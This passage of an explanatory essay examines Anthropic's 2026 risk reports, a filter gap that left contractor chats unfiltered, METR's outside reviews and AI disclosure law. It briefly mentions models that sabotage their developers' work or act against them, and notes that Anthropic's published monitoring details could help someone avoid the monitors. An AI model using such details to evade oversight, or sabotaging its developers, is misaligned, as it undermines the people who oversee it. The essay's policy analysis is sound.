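The rules are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development. The new version relies more on disclosure, a choice similar to the one Congress made in 1969 with the National Environmental Policy Act.

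Anthropic's policy requires it to issue a risk report every three to six months. For each threat, the report describes how the harm could happen, what Anthropic's models can do and how well its safeguards work. It then assesses the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic's case depends heavily on marginal risk, it must also compare itself with its competitors. The policy does not require a probability or an expected number of deaths.

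Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version can't judge whether to agree with it. A model is "highly capable" if it has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic could therefore redact most of its analysis of biological weapons without needing outside review, as long as its models stayed below that threshold.

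In a compulsory review, neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and they judge the redactions as well as the reasoning. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, and they can publish anything that doesn't reveal confidential information.

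Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July. Several of the changes concern who sees which information. The trust in the table is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

| | Version 3.0, February | Version 3.4, July |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of reviewers | Anthropic, after consulting its board and the trust | Anthropic, with the trust's approval |
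| Reviews beyond the compulsory ones | At Anthropic's discretion | The trust can also request one |
| What each reviewer sees | The whole report | Possibly only some sections, if every section goes to at least one reviewer |
| Employees who see the unredacted report | All staff with ordinary clearance | At least 200 |
| Redactions in the public version | Allowed for reasons such as safety and trade secrets | The same, but Anthropic must disclose each one and tries to explain it briefly |

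The trust gained power over reviews, and readers can now at least see where text is missing, but fewer employees may see the full report. Anthropic attributed this restriction to the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. Dividing a report among reviewers also limits what each can check, because someone who reads only the biology section can't compare its claims about security with the security section.

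### A rating without a number

The first of the new reports, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), considers the risk that individuals or small groups with limited resources use a model to obtain a known chemical or biological weapon. It rates this risk as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic wrote that past attacks had been rare, with limited casualties, and that preliminary analysis suggested AI could materially increase their number. It cited Righetti's model for GovAI but did not say which of Righetti's figures it accepted, and it gave no probability of its own.

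Anthropic gave more detail about what its models could do, but some of the evidence was old. Its most capable model was Claude Opus 4.6, yet the results of the planning trial and of the experts' long conversations came from Opus 4, released nine months earlier. In that trial, people with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet, below the threshold of 2.8. A better model might have exceeded it. Anthropic explained that it saves these expensive trials for weaker models, where the result decides which safeguards to use, and gives stronger models the stronger safeguards anyway.

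This is a sensible way to choose safeguards, but it makes the risk harder to estimate. If nobody knows how much the newest model would help an attacker without filters, the rating depends more on how well the filters work. Anthropic acknowledged significant uncertainty about the risk. It did not know how skilled the attackers would be, experts disagreed about how much tacit knowledge mattered, and its tests used harmless substitutes for the real tasks.

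Righetti's figures show how vague the wording is. In his model, AI that passes both thresholds and has no safeguards adds about 0.85 percentage points to the annual chance of an epidemic and 12,000 expected deaths a year. If safeguards prevented 95 per cent of that increase, about 0.04 percentage points a year, or 1 in 2,400, would remain, with 600 expected deaths. Some readers would call a chance of 1 in 2,400 very low, but few would say the same of 600 expected deaths a year.

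In April Anthropic assessed a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of that assessment, the model had probably crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make known weapons, and could save even experts substantial time. Anthropic kept the risk rating at "very low but not negligible", counting on its safeguards to offset the model's greater ability.

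### Eleven months without filters

Some of those safeguards, the filters that block help with biological weapons, did not run on any of Anthropic's contractor conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic pays outside firms whose workers converse with its models and judge the answers, and it uses the results to improve the models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the disclosure, which Anthropic made in its second risk report, published on 14 August.

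The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which switched off both the filters and the logging that would have revealed the problem. The outside firms were responsible for vetting the workers, and many of these firms could not have screened out even the relatively unskilled attackers in Anthropic's scenario. The February report had not considered this route.

Anthropic then searched for signs of harm by having Claude Sonnet 5 scan everything the workers had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and deliberate safety testing accounted for all but 62 of the rest. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk.

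That conclusion depends on how many harmful conversations the scan missed, which nobody can learn by reading the ones it flagged. Randomly sampling the unflagged exchanges wouldn't help much either. If staff read 3,000 of them and found none harmful, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1 in 1,000, which still allows 133,000 harmful exchanges among 133 million. A better check would be to plant transcripts known to be harmful and count how many the scan catches.

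Although Anthropic had seen no harm, it raised the rating for known weapons to "low" and corrected February's rating to match, because the discovery suggested an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This was a good reason to change the estimate, since the search for misuse could reassure people only about this gap, not about gaps that nobody had found.

A gap in coverage can matter far more than the quality of the filter. Suppose a filter stops 99 of every 100 dangerous requests it checks. If it covers all traffic, 1 per cent get through. If a tenth of dangerous requests bypass it, about 11 per cent get through, and cutting the filter's miss rate tenfold only lowers that to about 10 per cent. Ord and colleagues had made the same point about collider safety, where a possible flaw in the safety argument mattered more than the tiny risk calculated within it.

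In a second failure on the same platforms, a few contractors obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For roughly two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April and cut off the access within 90 minutes.

The Next Web noted that companies rarely correct their own earlier safety reports. Anthropic published this correction about four months after the gap closed, whereas TEPCO took nearly three years to give its regulator the 15.7-metre estimate.

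### What does "low" mean?

In its August report, Anthropic also raised its rating for harm from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". Axios reported that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. But Anthropic also wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", and that it had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. The report therefore included two one-step increases, one because a safeguard had failed and the other because Anthropic had become less sure of its reasoning, and readers could not tell this difference from the labels alone.

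The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, so the conclusion depends partly on feel. He would have been inclined to rate the risk from misalignment as medium.

Anthropic gave numbers for one threat, new biological weapons far more destructive than known ones. According to Mowshowitz, it put the chance that a given well-resourced group tries to make one at 1 to 10 per cent, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10 per cent, and the chance that somebody then uses or accidentally releases the weapon at 5 to 20 per cent per decade. The overall estimates range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade.

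Because these numbers are public, readers can check and dispute them in ways that the label "low" alone would not allow. Multiplying the low ends gives 1 in 200,000 for a single group, and multiplying the high ends gives 1 in 500. The published overall figures are both exactly ten times higher. Mowshowitz asked how many groups Anthropic had in mind, and the arithmetic suggests ten. He also thought several inputs were too low, including the chance of use, given how often dangerous materials have escaped by accident.

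At these numbers, even a "low" risk can be serious. One in 50 per decade is about 0.2 per cent a year. A source Anthropic cited in February put the output lost to Covid-19 at $13.8 trillion by 2024. A 0.2 per cent annual chance of the same loss is an expected loss of about $28 billion a year, and Anthropic expects a new weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as Covid-19. Not all of this risk would come from AI, let alone from Anthropic.

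The labels are even harder to compare over time because the thresholds have changed. In February, the policy's threshold for new weapons covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers. In May, Anthropic changed this to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. By August, according to The Next Web, Anthropic thought its models might give relevant attackers significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. Because of that possible uplift, the models might have met the February threshold.

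### METR's review of the February report

Anthropic had tried outside review before its policy required it. In 2025 it wrote a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, and gave METR, the non-profit that had reviewed the gpt-oss study, the passages it removed from the public version. Anthropic (2025) said these passages would help people misuse its models or reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit. It also asked METR whether the redactions were appropriate. METR noted that it had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and that its methods would not stop a developer that set out to game the review.

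In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6, again with an unredacted copy. It then reviewed one section of the February risk report, in which Anthropic rated the risk from AI-automated research as "very low". The concern was that a model able to do scientists' work could advance dangerous technologies, including AI itself, faster than society could adapt.

Anthropic could no longer determine from its tests whether Opus 4.6 matched an entry-level researcher. The model scored 0.613 on one set of research tasks, and a score below 0.6 would have let Anthropic rule this out. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 technical staff whether the model, with better supporting software, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of them thought it could.

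METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains why this was weak evidence. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the survey results would have been the same whether all 16 people put the chance at 2 per cent or 45 per cent. METR suggested adding an option such as "less than 1 per cent", or letting people write any number.

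The counting was also wrong. Five of the 16 had at first given a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, but it did not contact the people whose answers implied less risk. Four of the five then chose the lowest option. The fifth never directly answered the question, but METR found that Anthropic had counted that person as a no. METR saw no sign that anyone had strongly pressured the five, though it had read only summaries of the conversations. The survey's title and introduction also told staff that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached the next safety level.

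METR's other main objection was that the survey concerned replacing researchers, but a model could greatly speed up research without replacing all of them. For example, it could run every experiment while people chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous science. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on the February report alone. Anthropic published the rating before those months of public use, so although its conclusion was right, its published evidence had not justified it.

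METR did not examine the sections on chemical and biological weapons, so its review doesn't support the rating that Anthropic later had to correct. The review does suggest that similar questions about those sections would have been worthwhile. A reviewer might have found the gap by asking for a list of every way people could access a model and which filters ran on each. The Kansas laboratory panel found missing escape routes in much the same way.

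### Who can stop a review?

Anthropic could have vetoed publication during the review, but it did not, and it removed nothing from METR's text. METR was free to say throughout that a review was under way, so the public would probably have noticed if the result had never appeared. That made the veto less dangerous, but a reviewer who knows that a company can block a report may still soften it. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions, and the rules for compulsory reviews in Anthropic's policy already come close to that.

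METR got better terms in a wider exercise in early 2026. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk that AI agents act against their developers inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed. In a post collected in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR says that the companies "had no editorial control". METR also says that, except where the report noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers can't verify that statement, but it is useful because the most important thing to know about a redaction is whether the missing text would change anyone's mind.

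Whether a review is compulsory still depends largely on Anthropic's own judgement, because the company decides whether a model has crossed the threshold for automated research. Under version 3.4 of its policy, the threshold is crossed if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost. It is also crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, or the company expects it to, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said in the August report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Below the threshold, the company can redact a report heavily without an outside review, unless the trust asks for one.

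OpenAI instead reports whether a model has reached its High or Critical level, each defined by what a model can do. An outside expert with access to Astra could test whether it finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-protected systems, but no test can show whether a risk is "very low". However, OpenAI's levels leave out much of what determines the harm, including whether the filters are running. OpenAI also kept its biology thresholds for gpt-oss from METR. The Next Web found nothing from Anthropic's rivals comparable to Anthropic's August disclosures about its own safeguards.

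### What the law requires

Anthropic describes its scaling policy as voluntary and has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. The main duties come from the European Union and California.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives them one way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm from such risks, including help with biological weapons. They may give each estimate as a number or a verbal score.

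When a signatory releases a new model, it sends the EU's AI Office a report on it. It must also have independent evaluators test the model, with exceptions such as when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when the company can't find qualified evaluators. The company has to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules since 2 August 2026.

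California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks before releasing a new model, and to say how far outside evaluators were involved. Catastrophic risks include the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Developers must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally.

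SB 53 lets developers redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the law protects reasonable statements made in good faith. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

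Neither set of rules requires a company to give a numerical probability, so a company could comply with a phrase like "very low but not negligible", as agencies could after the Council on Environmental Quality dropped its worst-case rule in 1986.

The duties to report incidents would probably not have covered Anthropic's filter gap either. Both sets of rules define reportable incidents mostly by harm, such as deaths or serious injuries, and Anthropic found none. The EU code goes further and requires a company to update its report to the AI Office if it has reason to think its case for accepting a risk no longer holds. Eleven months without filters would arguably qualify, but the public might never hear of the update.

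### What has to stay secret

Some secrecy is justified. If Anthropic had announced the filter gap while it was still open, people seeking help with a biological weapon would have learned that they could try to get it by taking a job with one of the company's contractors. Once the gap was closed, publishing it carried little risk and let other developers check for the same mistake. Publishing a weakness is often dangerous only until someone fixes it, so a company can delay disclosure instead of withholding it permanently.

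Other details stay sensitive for longer. In its August report, Anthropic explains which internal uses of its models it monitors, what share it samples and what it skips. Mowshowitz used these details to argue that the gaps in monitoring were too predictable. The same details could also help someone avoid the monitors, which is a drawback of letting critics examine them.

Commercial secrecy is harder to judge because the company benefits from it. Anthropic's policy allows it to redact trade secrets and technical details of how it trains its models. Publishing these might speed up other developers, which could increase the risk, but a company would want to keep them from its competitors even if publishing them were safe. Someone without a stake in the company has to decide whether the safety reason justifies the redactions.

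In August, Anthropic gave part of that job to one of its own models, an instance of Mythos 5. The model had access to internal messages and documents, and Anthropic asked it whether the draft misrepresented or hid anything. According to The Next Web, the model wrote that the main section was candid but that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had entirely removed one of the most informative incidents about its models' behaviour, when it could have published a less detailed account. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. The exercise was useful, but a model that Anthropic trained can't count as an independent reviewer of the risk from Anthropic's models. The trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not.

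The need for secrecy doesn't explain why these numbers are missing. An attacker would learn nothing useful, and a competitor not much, from hearing that a company puts the annual chance of an epidemic at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, or that it assumes its filters cover 99 per cent of traffic. When the AEC told Congress in 1965 that an accident's consequences could be "substantially more", it feared how opponents would use the figures. AI developers may have the better reason that they don't trust their estimates enough to publish them. In that case they could publish a wide range and say what it depends on, as Anthropic did for new weapons.
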